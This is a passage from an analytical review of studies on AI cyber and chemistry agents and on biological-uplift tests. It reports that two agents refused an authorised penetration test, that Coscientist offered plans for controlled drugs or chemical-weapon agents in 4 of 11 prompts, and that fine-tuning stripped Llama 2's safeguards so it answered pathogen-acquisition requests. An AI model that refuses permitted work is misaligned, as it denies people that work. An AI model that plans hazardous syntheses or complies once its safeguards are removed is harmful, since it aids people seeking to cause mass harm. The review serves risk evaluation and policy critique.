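| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 13 | 25.4 |

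ARTEMIS with mixed models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but it would have come third if ranked by valid findings alone. There were too few testers for meaningful statistical tests. Two of the existing agents refused the task and a third stalled early, so those three found nothing.

False alarms were the agents' clearest weakness. Seven of the 22 findings from the two ARTEMIS versions were invalid, compared with two of the professionals' 71. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make. Its reliance on text also made it miss a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found through a graphical interface. But that same reliance helped both versions get into an old server that the professionals gave up on because modern browsers would not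 open its page.

Lin and colleagues emphasise that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version used GPT-5 and outscored only half the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only model fees, not the cost of the people who watched the agents throughout.

The team released ARTEMIS as open-source software. They repeated the four reasons from Cybench and added that existing autonomous tools were closed products that many defenders could not obtain. Their results weaken the claim that the release added little risk. GPT-5 outscored five professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, but only two inside Codex and none inside the agent from Cybench. So the published software made a widely available model considerably better at attacking a real network. The results also strengthen the case that the release helps defenders,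 who gain the same improvement and can use it with permission and without hurrying.

ARTEMIS had almost no advantage on Cybench. With GPT-5 it solved 48.6% of the tasks, compared with 45.9% for the simpler agent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. ARTEMIS was designed to keep track of many leads over many hours, and a puzzle on one machine gives it little opportunity to do that, so a sandbox test alone would have missed what it added. Benchmarks that score only successes also leave out false alarms, which waste investigators' time.

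In a sandbox, unlike in a live test, the experimenters know which flaws are present, so they can measure what an agent misses. They can also repeat a run hundreds of times or give the same tasks to a model released two years later. Nobody can repeat the ARTEMIS experiment exactly, because the flaws in the university's network are gone. Sandboxes also permit destructive attacks. One goal in CVE-Bench was to make a website unresponsive, which would have broken the rules on the live network.

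The live test was not fully realistic either. The IT staff knew about it and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The professionals had four days of access, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The results show what agents and people could find on a real network, but not whether they would have gone undetected.

### Scores that went out of date

When Zhang, Perry and colleagues released Cybench, they argued that agents' inability to solve difficult tasks limited the risk. Wang and colleagues wrote that even the best agents struggled with CyberGym. Both statements were accurate at the time but soon became outdated.

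| Benchmark | Best score in the original paper | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 17.5% (August 2024) | 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (by December 2025), close to the maximum for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
| CVE-Bench | 13% in the abstract (March 2025) | 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of the 40 tasks (February 2026) |
| CyberGym | 17.9% on the full set, 22.0% on a sample (2025) | Close to the maximum for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |

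The later CVE-Bench score is more impressive than it looks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gives its models neither a description of the flaw nor the source code, and it reports the average for a single try, whereas the Illinois group allowed five. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, but that can't explain most of the rise from 13% to 90%.

Lin and colleagues attribute the 55% Cybench score to the agent that Stanford published in 2024, running on a newer model. The agent's success rate had tripled because Anthropic had improved the model inside it. Later models can therefore strengthen an agent that researchers released because it was weak, and the researchers cannot take it back. Withholding the agent would have had a limited effect, however, because most of the improvement came from the models, which other people could connect to a simple loop of their own.

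The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) that scores above 80% were common on both Cybench and CyberGym by November 2026, but cautioned that nearly all such scores come from agents working through set problems alone. Researchers have responded with broader tests, such as *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which covers both discovering and repairing flaws. Its impact statement acknowledges that the same abilities could make attacks easier, but argues that developing safeguards requires transparent evaluation.

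Progress at finding unknown flaws is harder to measure than progress at exploiting known ones. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level that month and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warns that the increase may partly reflect the money spent on searching. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget.

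In November 2026, OpenAI announced a specialised security model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the model found 81 serious flaws in Firefox that earlier AI models had missed when they searched the browser's code. In a separate test, it found 40.3% of the flaws in a set of web applications without seeing their source code. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reported that the model also built working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model using the same research software.

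OpenAI reported the Firefox flaws to Mozilla, the browser's maker, which soon began releasing fixes. OpenAI initially limited the model to customers it had approved, so academics who want to repeat these tests need the company's permission, even if they publish their own code.

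## Laboratory experiments run by chemistry agents

An agent needs a laboratory to make chemicals, whereas a hacking agent needs only a computer because its target is also software. Somebody has to stock the laboratory, connect the machines and prepare the samples. Two university groups described chemistry agents in April 2023, and both later published physical experiments in leading journals. The products of those experiments were ordinary and harmless, and the hazardous part of the work was the planning, which does not require a laboratory.

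### How Coscientist divides the work

Gabe Gomes, a chemist at Carnegie Mellon University, built Coscientist with his doctoral students Daniil Boiko and Robert MacKnight. Gomes says in Scientific American's *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab* (2026) that the university was setting up a $50 million "cloud lab", which scientists operate remotely by writing code, and that he worried his colleagues would not use it. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, he saw a way to let them give instructions in plain English. The group finished its preprint four weeks later.

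The system is built around the Planner, a copy of GPT-4 that can search the web, run code, consult equipment manuals, and send an experiment to the laboratory. A separate module carries out each of these four commands. The web-search module is a language model that writes the queries, reads the pages and returns an answer. The module that runs code contains no language model and returns any error messages to the Planner, which can then correct its program.

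The manuals were necessary because GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021 and did not cover some of the equipment. The researchers divided a robot's manual into sections and used another OpenAI model to convert each section into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When the Planner sent a query, the module converted it in the same way and returned the sections with the most similar embeddings. This allowed Coscientist to operate a heating and shaking device released after GPT-4's training ended.

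*Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, the *Nature* paper, first tests Coscientist's modules separately. In one test, seven models or combinations of model and search had to explain how to make seven common compounds, such as painkillers. Boiko graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark. GPT-4 with web search got full marks in every trial for four compounds and was the only one to pass on a fifth. On the other two, it scored below some of the models without search. The paper acknowledges that the grading was subjective. Boiko had also designed the test and much of Coscientist.

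Coscientist's first robot tasks were simple. It wrote working programs to draw patterns with food colouring on a plate of 96 small wells. It then identified three colours on a plate from light absorption measurements, but only after the researchers prompted it to think about how different colours absorb light. It also wrote code that ran successfully at Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial remote laboratory, but the equipment there injected an air bubble along with the sample. The researchers took this as a sign that cloud labs need automatic quality control.

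### Two reactions, with people moving the plates

The main experiment used the Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, two standard ways of joining carbon atoms using palladium. Coscientist received the names of the reactions and a description of the equipment and materials. It looked up the reactions, chose ingredients, calculated volumes and wrote a program for the robot. About half the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia. The program contained a wrong command for the heating device, which Coscientist corrected after consulting the manual. Chemical analysis confirmed that both reactions had formed the intended products.

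Human and machine divided the work as follows:

| Step | Done by |
|---|---|
| Choosing the two reactions | Researchers |
| Supplying the ingredients as ready-made solutions | Researchers |
| Looking up the reactions and their conditions | Coscientist |
| Choosing among the ingredients on the plate | Coscientist |
| Calculating volumes and writing the program | Coscientist |
| Measuring out, heating and shaking | Robot |
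| Moving the plates | Researchers |
| Analysing the products | Researchers |

According to the *Nature* paper, people moved the plates but took no part in the decisions. That is accurate for the steps between the request and the finished program, but the researchers had already limited the options on the plate to a handful of starting materials, two catalysts, two bases and one solvent. When the researchers repeated the planning stage, Coscientist's selections varied from run to run, but it never chose an ingredient that belonged to the wrong reaction.

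Publicity for the paper made the result sound cleaner than it was. In *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, an article for the US National Science Foundation, Stoughton writes that the system designed the procedure in under four minutes and "nailed it on the first try", but later describes the faulty command. Carnegie Mellon University, in *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery* (2023), presents the work as the first time a non-organic system had designed, planned and executed a chemistry experiment. "Executed" overstates the system's role, since people prepared the solutions and moved the plates.

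A further test examined whether Coscientist could improve a reaction by learning from its results. No laboratory was involved. The researchers used two published datasets that give the yield for every combination of conditions, so the agent could "run" an experiment by looking up the answer. It had 20 guesses, enough to cover 5.2% of the combinations in one dataset and 6.9% in the other, which implies roughly 385 and 290 combinations. The score for each guess was

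normalised advantage = (*y* − *y*ₘₑₐₙ) / (*y*ₘₐₓ − *y*ₘₑₐₙ)

where *y* is the yield of the chosen combination, *y*ₘₑₐₙ the average yield and *y*ₘₐₓ the highest. A score of 1 is the best possible, 0 is what random guessing would achieve on average, and a negative score is worse than random.

GPT-4's guesses improved over the rounds. On the Suzuki dataset, they also beat Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment. The datasets were public, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training, but the researchers argue that its first guesses would have been better if it had. That makes recall less likely, though GPT-4 could have learned general trends from the data without remembering the best answer.

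### The hazard test

Boiko and colleagues separately tested whether Coscientist would help make dangerous substances. They gave the system 11 prompts based on US lists of controlled drugs and a list of known chemical weapon agents. In four cases, it offered a plan and tried to consult the equipment documentation for carrying it out. In five, it refused after searching for information about the substance, and in two it refused immediately. The researchers did not make any of the substances.

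The researchers called the four plans from 11 runs (36%) alarming. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is about 15% to 65%, and they did not choose the prompts at random. The result shows that the refusals were unreliable but gives little idea of how unreliable. The total also combines illegal drugs with weapons, although plans for the two could differ greatly in how much harm they do.

The count includes any plan Coscientist produced, whether or not it would have worked. Coscientist relied on web search, but the test did not compare it with a person using a search engine. The test therefore measured the agent's willingness to help rather than uplift, the added capability it would give a user.

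The researchers worried even more about the late refusals than about the four plans, because the refusals depended on what the agent happened to find. They recommended that specialists review sensitive experiments, that developers add software to flag potentially harmful molecules, and that operators control access to such systems. They also argued that monitored cloud labs are safer than machines connected directly to the internet. A cloud lab's staff can stop an order whatever the agent has decided, but they can't stop someone from taking a plan to a private laboratory.

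The laboratory experiment showed that Coscientist could run single-step reactions with safe ingredients that people had laid out for it, and the hazard test showed that it would sometimes plan a dangerous synthesis. Nobody tested whether it could obtain materials, carry a long synthesis through several stages, or recover when a step failed, so the two results together do not show that it could make chemical weapons by itself.

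The hazard test had its own section and figure in the main text of the preprint. The *Nature* version moved it to the supplementary information and mentions it in a single sentence of the main text. This may have drawn less attention to the dangerous examples, but it also made the warning easier for ordinary readers to miss.

### A release that waits for regulation

In the preprint, the group promised to include its data, code and prompts in later versions. In the *Nature* paper, published eight months later, it cited "safety concerns" and put off full release until the United States had developed regulations on AI and its scientific applications. It did publish the outputs behind its quantitative analysis and a simpler version of the system, which it said might not give the same results.

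According to the same statement, others could reproduce the outcomes with existing software for building agents. This seems to weaken the reason for withholding the code, since keeping it private offers little protection if anyone can rebuild the system. If rebuilding it is hard, other scientists cannot easily check the result.

The two claims are compatible if Gomes's team wanted to stop only people who could run the finished code but could not rebuild it from the paper.

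Few people would have fitted that description in this case, though. Running physical experiments with Coscientist's code required a robot, reagents and the ability to use both, and a person with all of that could probably have assembled the software or found someone to do it. Those who wanted only a plan didn't need the laboratory modules, because a language model with web search would do, and existing frameworks already combined the two. The code and prompts could still have saved either kind of user some time, but if the work was as easy to reproduce as the paper described, withholding them caused a modest delay at best.

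"Reproduce" may also have meant something looser than usual in science. The paper gives no example of an outsider repeating the experiments. An agent built on a different framework would be a new system with similar abilities, so it would show that the general approach works but would not confirm the reported scores. The reviewers' access to the web application was better evidence for the scores, but no one else had that access. Carnegie Mellon University nonetheless told the public that the work is "fully traceable and reproducible" because Coscientist records every step. Although readers could examine the published outputs, they had no way to rerun the program that produced them.

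The condition is also hard to apply. The paper names no law, agency or date, so an outsider cannot tell when it has been met. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' 90-day deadline for security flaws makes clear when publication can go ahead. At the end of October 2023, days after *Nature* accepted the paper, President Biden issued an executive order on AI. According to Stoughton, Gomes was one of several researchers advising the government on such efforts, so he had some reason to expect rules to follow. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

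Gomes's group does not appear to have announced a full release since then. In the March 2026 issue of Scientific American, Gomes discusses Coscientist's origins and his group's work with it, including one of the largest collections of data on chemical reaction speeds. He does not mention releasing the rest of the code. On misuse, he says it is "up to society to minimize the downsides".

He also describes a student who joined in 2024 with no programming background and, with help from language models, soon handled the computational side of the group's projects. The example illustrates why the group built the system and why it worried about misuse, since a tool that helps a chemist who cannot program may also help someone who intends harm. However, one student's progress is not a measurement of uplift.

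### ChemCrow's syntheses

Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Rochester in New York State built ChemCrow, and IBM researchers joined them for the later version. ChemCrow gives GPT-4 specialised chemistry programs that can predict the product of a reaction, plan how to make a molecule, find its price or check whether someone has patented it. By contrast, Coscientist mostly searches for information and writes code.

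*ChemCrow* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) described a system of the same name with 13 tools. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2024, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, described 18, including a connection to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic chemistry platform. ChemCrow found the molecules for an insect repellent and three known catalysts, planned their synthesis and sent instructions to the robots, which made them. When the platform rejected a procedure, for example because it called for too little solvent, ChemCrow revised it until it was accepted. A person would normally have to make such corrections.

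All four syntheses produced the expected compounds. According to the article, someone with access to the same tools could probably have got the same result by using them one by one. ChemCrow saved labour and required less knowledge of the individual programs, but the chemical expertise came largely from IBM's planning software.

In a fifth, more collaborative experiment, the researchers had ChemCrow train a statistical model on existing data and suggest a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of a particular colour. The target was peak absorption at a wavelength of 369 nanometres. The compound was new, but when the researchers had it made and measured, its peak was at 336 nanometres.

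The researchers also compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks. Four expert chemists generally preferred ChemCrow, especially on harder problems, while GPT-4 did better on a few easy ones whose answers it had probably memorised. A second copy of GPT-4, used as a grader, rated the answers from GPT-4 alone higher because they were fluent and looked complete, but the experts found false chemistry in many of them.

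That finding also matters for hazard tests, because a model that cannot detect bad chemistry cannot assess whether a dangerous-looking plan would work. An automatic count of such plans may therefore overstate or understate the danger. An expert in the relevant chemistry has to read them, which is slow and exposes another person to the material.

### A safety check and a change of view

Coscientist's refusals seem to have come from GPT-4 itself, whereas ChemCrow has a separate check in ordinary software. When a user asks ChemCrow to make a molecule or explain how to make it, the software compares the molecule with international lists of chemical weapons and the materials for making them. ChemCrow stops if the molecule is on a list and warns the user if it only resembles a listed one. Another tool checks for explosives, and a third summarises the risks of handling a substance. ChemCrow also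 asks the user's permission before it starts an experiment on the robots.

A fixed check has the advantage of giving the same answer every time, however the language model interprets the request. The article illustrates the check with an example but gives no error rate, so its performance is hard to compare with the results from the 11 prompts in the Coscientist test. Asking the user for permission prevents accidents, but it does not protect anyone from a user who intends harm. Any safeguard in software that people run on their own computers has much the same limitation, because they control the software.

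*A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (2024) says the developers added safety checks to prevent malicious use. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes the weapons check more modestly, as "created to reduce unintended risks".

The group's view of misuse had changed by then. Bran and colleagues warned of "a significant risk of misuse" in the abstract of the 2023 preprint. They also devoted a section to misuse, argued that connecting a model to tools could weaken its built-in safeguards, and called for additional protection. The journal article's discussion of risk instead covers accidents, faulty reasoning and intellectual property. It states that extensive safeguards "are not currently essential" because ChemCrow's risks are similar to those of using the individual open-source tools, though new tools could change that.

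This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that ChemCrow adds to what people could already do. It is consistent with the admission that an expert could have run the same syntheses without ChemCrow. But it is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that ChemCrow lowers the barrier for non-experts because the separate tools are difficult to learn and combine. If combining the tools helps well-meaning beginners, it could also help those who intend harm. Some of the tools were also not open-source. RoboRXN belongs to IBM, and the reaction classifier is a commercial product.

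The public code omits some of ChemCrow's tools, and the group's stated reasons for this changed. In an early notice on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the group said that some tools were missing "because of API usage restrictions and dual-use concern". (An API lets one program use another, and its owner can set terms for that use.) In a later PyPI notice, the group gave only the API restrictions as the reason. Both times, it warned that the package would not reproduce the paper's results.

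The later notice fits the more relaxed view of risk in the article, although neither explains the change. The notice also shows that a safety decision can be hard to tell from a licensing problem, because the group could not have given away IBM's platform even if it had considered the release safe.

ChemCrow's developers published more than Coscientist's. They released part of the code and all the experiments reported in the article, so readers can follow the agent's choices step by step. But outsiders still cannot repeat the syntheses without access to IBM's robots, and Coscientist was in a similar position. For physical experiments, control over the laboratory was a stronger barrier than control over the code, and the companies and universities that owned the equipment had that control.

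### Experiments in a simulated laboratory

Researchers have since built many more chemistry agents. *ChemWorld* (2026) cites several that work with robots, including one made up of multiple cooperating agents. *ChemWorld* instead gives agents a simulated laboratory, where mistakes cannot hurt anyone and other researchers can replay each experiment exactly. The simulation serves much the same purpose as the sandboxes in the security studies.

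Its developers released far more than the teams behind Coscientist and ChemCrow. The public version, which anyone may use and modify under its licence, includes the working code, the experimental protocols, and records of each action and the simulator's response. It also includes a program that checks whether the files match the published results. It apparently omits login credentials, raw data from the language-model companies, and some of the random numbers used to set up the simulations.

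With such a release, outsiders can check nearly every step without hiring a robot or waiting for a regulation. The simulator's developers also have less reason for caution, since the program operates no laboratory equipment. But they give up the evidence that only physical work provides. A simulated laboratory contains only the faults its programmers thought to include, and they could easily leave out one like the air bubble at Emerald Cloud Lab.

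## The MIT classroom exercise on acquiring pathogens

In the MIT classroom exercise, students used chatbots, with no agents or laboratory work. Soice and colleagues described the exercise in a short paper in June 2023, and two US senators cited the paper that month. Critics have since argued that policy writers rely on it far more than a class exercise can justify.

### One hour, three groups

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, conceived the study, which took place in a course called Safeguarding the Future. The participants worked in three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part. The participants had already heard experts discuss biological risks and knew that someone might start a pandemic on purpose.

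Each group had one computer for consulting chatbots, including GPT-4 (with a limit of 25 questions), the older GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and some open-source models. Students could also use search engines on their own devices. They had 60 minutes to get the chatbots to guide them through choosing a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and working out how to obtain it. Each group then reported what it had found and how hard it had been to get answers, and these reports were the study's data.

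The chatbots named candidate pathogens and outlined ways to obtain them. They answered most questions freely and refused none from one group. Soice and colleagues judged that the chatbots had largely matched what an expert would suggest but had overlooked one serious obstacle. They conclude in the abstract that as soon as scientists credibly identify a pandemic pathogen, language models will make it accessible to people with little or no laboratory training.

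The methods section, at the end of the paper, describes the study much more modestly, as a qualitative classroom exercise with no preregistration (a public plan made before the data come in), no repeated prompts and no detailed records. The paper also acknowledges that chatbots could not yet take a novice through the whole process, and certainly not in an hour. It attributes this mainly to how little is publicly known about which pathogens could cause a pandemic, and less to the models. The exercise could not test that explanation, because the students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to talk them through a laboratory procedure, and nobody checked whether they could have followed one.

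A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so without repeated prompts, nobody knows whether the answers were typical. The lack of logs also means outsiders can't tell which information came from a chatbot and which a student found with a search engine or already knew.

Even perfect records could not have shown whether chatbots gave any uplift over the internet alone, because no group worked without chatbots. The exercise gives a rough impression of what people could find using chatbots and the internet.

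### Whether the paper needed its details

Soice and colleagues said they published because they found the results worrying enough that others needed to know about them and put defences in place. They also considered the risk tolerable, because the pathogens the chatbots had discussed were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if someone released one.

The second reason is weaker than it appears. Elsewhere, the paper estimates that releasing one of these pathogens would kill a million people "in expectation", even with only a 5% chance of starting a pandemic. The expected harm from the publication would therefore be serious even if it made a release only very slightly more likely, although nobody can say whether it did so at all.

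Their justification also covers only "the existence of the vulnerability", which is the least specific level of detail in a publication. The paper goes further by naming the pathogens, outlining the routes and describing how some of the students dealt with refusals.

There is a case for that level of detail. The students' conversations were not on record, so other biologists had only the paper's description to judge whether the chatbots had been right. The weaknesses also involved many parties, including several chatbot developers, volunteers who modify open-source models, and biotechnology suppliers. A private warning might not have reached them all, and those it did reach could have ignored it. Esvelt has since had some experience of this with the paper's proposal to remove the most dangerous publications, under 1% of the biomedical literature by its estimate, from models' training data.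 In a 2025 presentation, he reported that many developers had received a dataset compiled for this purpose, but he did not know whether they used it.

The case against publishing the particulars is that the paper's proposals didn't depend on them. The paper proposed pruning the training data, having outside experts test models before release, and having suppliers check orders more strictly. A legislator could support all of this after reading only that novices had obtained candidate names and outline plans within an hour. The particulars could have gone privately to the companies concerned, as in coordinated disclosure, but the paper does not mention any advance notice to them. Although the information was already public, collecting it in one paper can still create an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

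In June 2023, Esvelt told Axios, for *Another AI threat*, that he opposed sharing the complete genomes of new viruses, which he compared to handing out "blueprints". His classroom paper contains no such genomes, but it does indicate where to look. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Esvelt also helped prepare a separate chatbot demonstration in 2023, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks. He later shared some of his chatbot conversations with The New York Times but withheld others he thought too dangerous.

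The paper was probably more specific than its purpose required. The best evidence is that Soice and Esvelt, with mostly new co-authors, published a follow-up four months later that left out much more and still made a detailed policy argument.

### A model without its safeguards

The follow-up concerned models with public weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further and undo its developer's safeguards. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, testing two versions of Meta's Llama 2, then the largest model of this kind. One was Meta's own chat version. The other had lost its safeguards through about $200 of further training, whereas training the original had cost millions.

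The 17 participants came from MIT and the Boston area. They ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, though none specialised in viruses. They had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a historical pathogen, which the researchers chose because people today have considerable immunity to it. Participants questioned both versions and could search the web to follow up on the answers.

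The researchers told participants to make their pretended malicious purpose obvious. They reasoned that a future model with reliable safeguards would refuse all dangerous requests, whereas the models of 2023 refused only blatant ones. If participants made only blatant requests, they expected Meta's version to behave much like a well-protected future model and the altered version to show the effect of removing those safeguards. Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely. Meta's version almost always refused their requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to help.

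To score the conversations, the researchers privately mapped several routes to the pathogen and listed the key information each required. No participant obtained everything needed for any route, although one came very close. False answers, including invented references, wasted a lot of the participants' time. When participants missed a piece of information, the researchers asked the altered model for it directly, and the model could provide it. They could cover a complete route with the model in under an hour. But they already knew what to ask and which answers to ignore, so this shows that the model contained the information, not that a novice could extract it.

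Gopal and colleagues redacted the key information from their results chart, so readers can see how many participants found each item but not what the items were. They printed short, selected excerpts from the conversations and withheld the full logs. Readers with "legitimate interests" could ask Esvelt, the corresponding author, for more, and he would consider each request individually. This is closer to managed access than the Illinois group's offer to share its prompt, because it at least requires a reason, but the paper does not explain how he would check that reason.

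Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the missing items were trivial or decisive, so they cannot judge how close "very close" was. They can still follow the argument about safeguards, since the excerpts show one version of the model refusing and the other complying.

### The missing comparison

In November 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*, a long critique of both studies. It argues that a study would need to show two things before anyone restricted open models on these grounds. The first is that models provide information people could not easily get elsewhere. The second is that a lack of this information, rather than of materials or practical skill, stops people from making biological weapons. Neither study had a group that used only the internet, so neither could establish even the first point. 1a3orn reported finding most of the alarming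 material from the classroom paper with a few searches.

That test was informal, and 1a3orn already knew what to search for, a weakness shared by the researchers' own run through the altered model. The objection is still correct. Both studies also let participants search the web, so neither measured what people would have achieved with chatbots alone.

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote in the paper that a model gathers and simplifies information, which lets people judge quickly whether a plan is feasible, and that apparent ease affects what people attempt. They said they were not claiming that the information was otherwise unattainable. 1a3orn answered that someone could have written the same paragraph about Google when search engines were new, and few people would have accepted it as a reason to ban them. The argument from ease is plausible, but it depends on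 how much time and effort a model saves, which a comparison group would have measured.

However, a useful comparison with an internet-only group would have measured how many checklist items each group found, and how quickly, rather than complete success. None of the 17 participants assembled a full plan, so an internet-only group could not have done worse by that standard. The study also does not rule out a modest success rate among similar people, since the Wilson interval for 0 of 17 runs from 0% to 18%.

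Jeff Kaufman, who worked with some of the paper's authors at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, thought the paper had mixed up two claims. In *Public Weights?* (2023), a post on the blog jefftk, he wrote that the paper demonstrated well that people can easily remove the safeguards from a public model. He considered it a separate question whether existing models already helped people to cause a pandemic, and he wanted a follow-up with a control group to test this. He guessed that people without a model would do considerably worse, but noted that a prediction market put the chance of that result at only 17%.

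Kaufman's distinction is the fairest way to read the study. The study has a proper comparison for the claim about safeguards, because the same people put the same questions to both versions of Llama 2, but it has none for the claim about danger.

One of the study's authors acknowledged in the discussion of *Propaganda or Science* that some of the criticism was justified. Another SecureBio employee pointed out that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to share, which helps to explain why their public case can look weak. The employee conceded that a researcher who has misread secret evidence is still wrong. Someone replied that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret information should hold its public reasoning to an especially high standard and pay trusted opponents to work with it. That would be a sensible use of managed access, since a critic who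 had seen the redacted checklist could have run the missing control group.

Some of the researchers soon took a more cautious public position. In *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities* (February 2024), Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan told the US standards agency that current models did not seem to increase biological risk significantly, though the models were advancing rapidly. They cited two new trials, which did have internet-only groups.

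### From the classroom to the legislature

By then, two senators had already cited the paper on the classroom exercise. On June 22, 2023, about two weeks after it appeared, Edward Markey and Gary Peters asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to study the harms of generative AI. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2023) cites the paper in a footnote, next to the Coscientist preprint, to support the cautious statement that AI "could help create chemical and biological weapons".

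The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, went further. As 1a3orn documents, it cited the exercise in an overview of catastrophic risks for the claim that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens. The students never got as far as asking for such instructions. In February 2025, Markey and Senator Ted Budd introduced a bill that would require the US health department to plan for biological and chemical threats involving AI. The announcement from Budd's office, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), describes a study "conducted by students" which found that chatbots can help untrained people "develop" dangerous viruses. The students took part in the study but did not conduct it, and nobody developed a virus. Soice and colleagues are partly responsible for these errors, because their summary warns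 that AI could let untrained people "identify, acquire, and release" such viruses, and their caveats come at the end.

Press coverage was often more careful. Science|Business reported that the chatbots had missed key steps and quoted Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that an average person lacks laboratory skills that take years to acquire. Oliver Crook, a researcher at Oxford, worried less about novices than about trained scientists moving into unfamiliar fields. If he is right, the exercise tested the wrong group, because its students had no scientific training.

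Esvelt presented the argument to a California Assembly committee in May 2025, at a hearing on automated decisions and advanced AI models. His slides, *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (2025), in which he redacted one item, stated that current models gave most malicious people only limited help but that substantial uplift was likely within one to three years. He recommended protection for whistleblowers, liability for developers, and mandatory safety tests with public but "suitably redacted" reports.

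By 2025 he had better evidence than the classroom exercise, including a test in which leading models outscored expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. He mentioned the students only in passing, to compare them with the participants in the Llama 2 study. He described that study on an extra slide, noting that it had "no internet-only control" and was meant to assess uncensored models. The slide listed 20 participants, but the paper lists 17.

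That September, California adopted a law on large AI developers. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) cite testimony from legislative hearings as a sign that advances in AI could pose catastrophic risks. The reference is too general to show whether Esvelt's presentation made any difference.

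## Controlled trials of whether models help novices in biology

The students in the MIT classroom exercise got answers from chatbots, but nobody knows how they would have done without them. A controlled trial can find out. Researchers give a model to some participants but not to others, ideally at random so that only luck separates the groups in other respects, and then compare the results. They usually report uplift as the difference between the two groups' success rates, or as a ratio:

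risk ratio = success rate with a model / success rate without it

A model can make people do worse, for example by leading them to spend time on an approach that fails. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not show.

RAND, an American research institute, published an early trial in January 2024. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) review the trial in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* and report no significant difference in how viable the plans were (*p* = 0.64). If models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large about 64%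 of the time. The trial is now mostly of historical interest because it had too few teams to detect anything but a large effect and its models dated from the summer of 2023.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, models scored very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions, even though each expert answered questions in their own speciality. One researcher recalled in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, that it was still unclear at that time whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

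*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial run by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants could spend up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and methods to use.

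All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and online forums (without posting), but the researchers blocked AI tools, email and chat. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

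Three of the five tasks, which the researchers called the core tasks, resembled the main stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive over several generations (core) | 69% | 55% |
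| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with models and five without completed the core tasks, so two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

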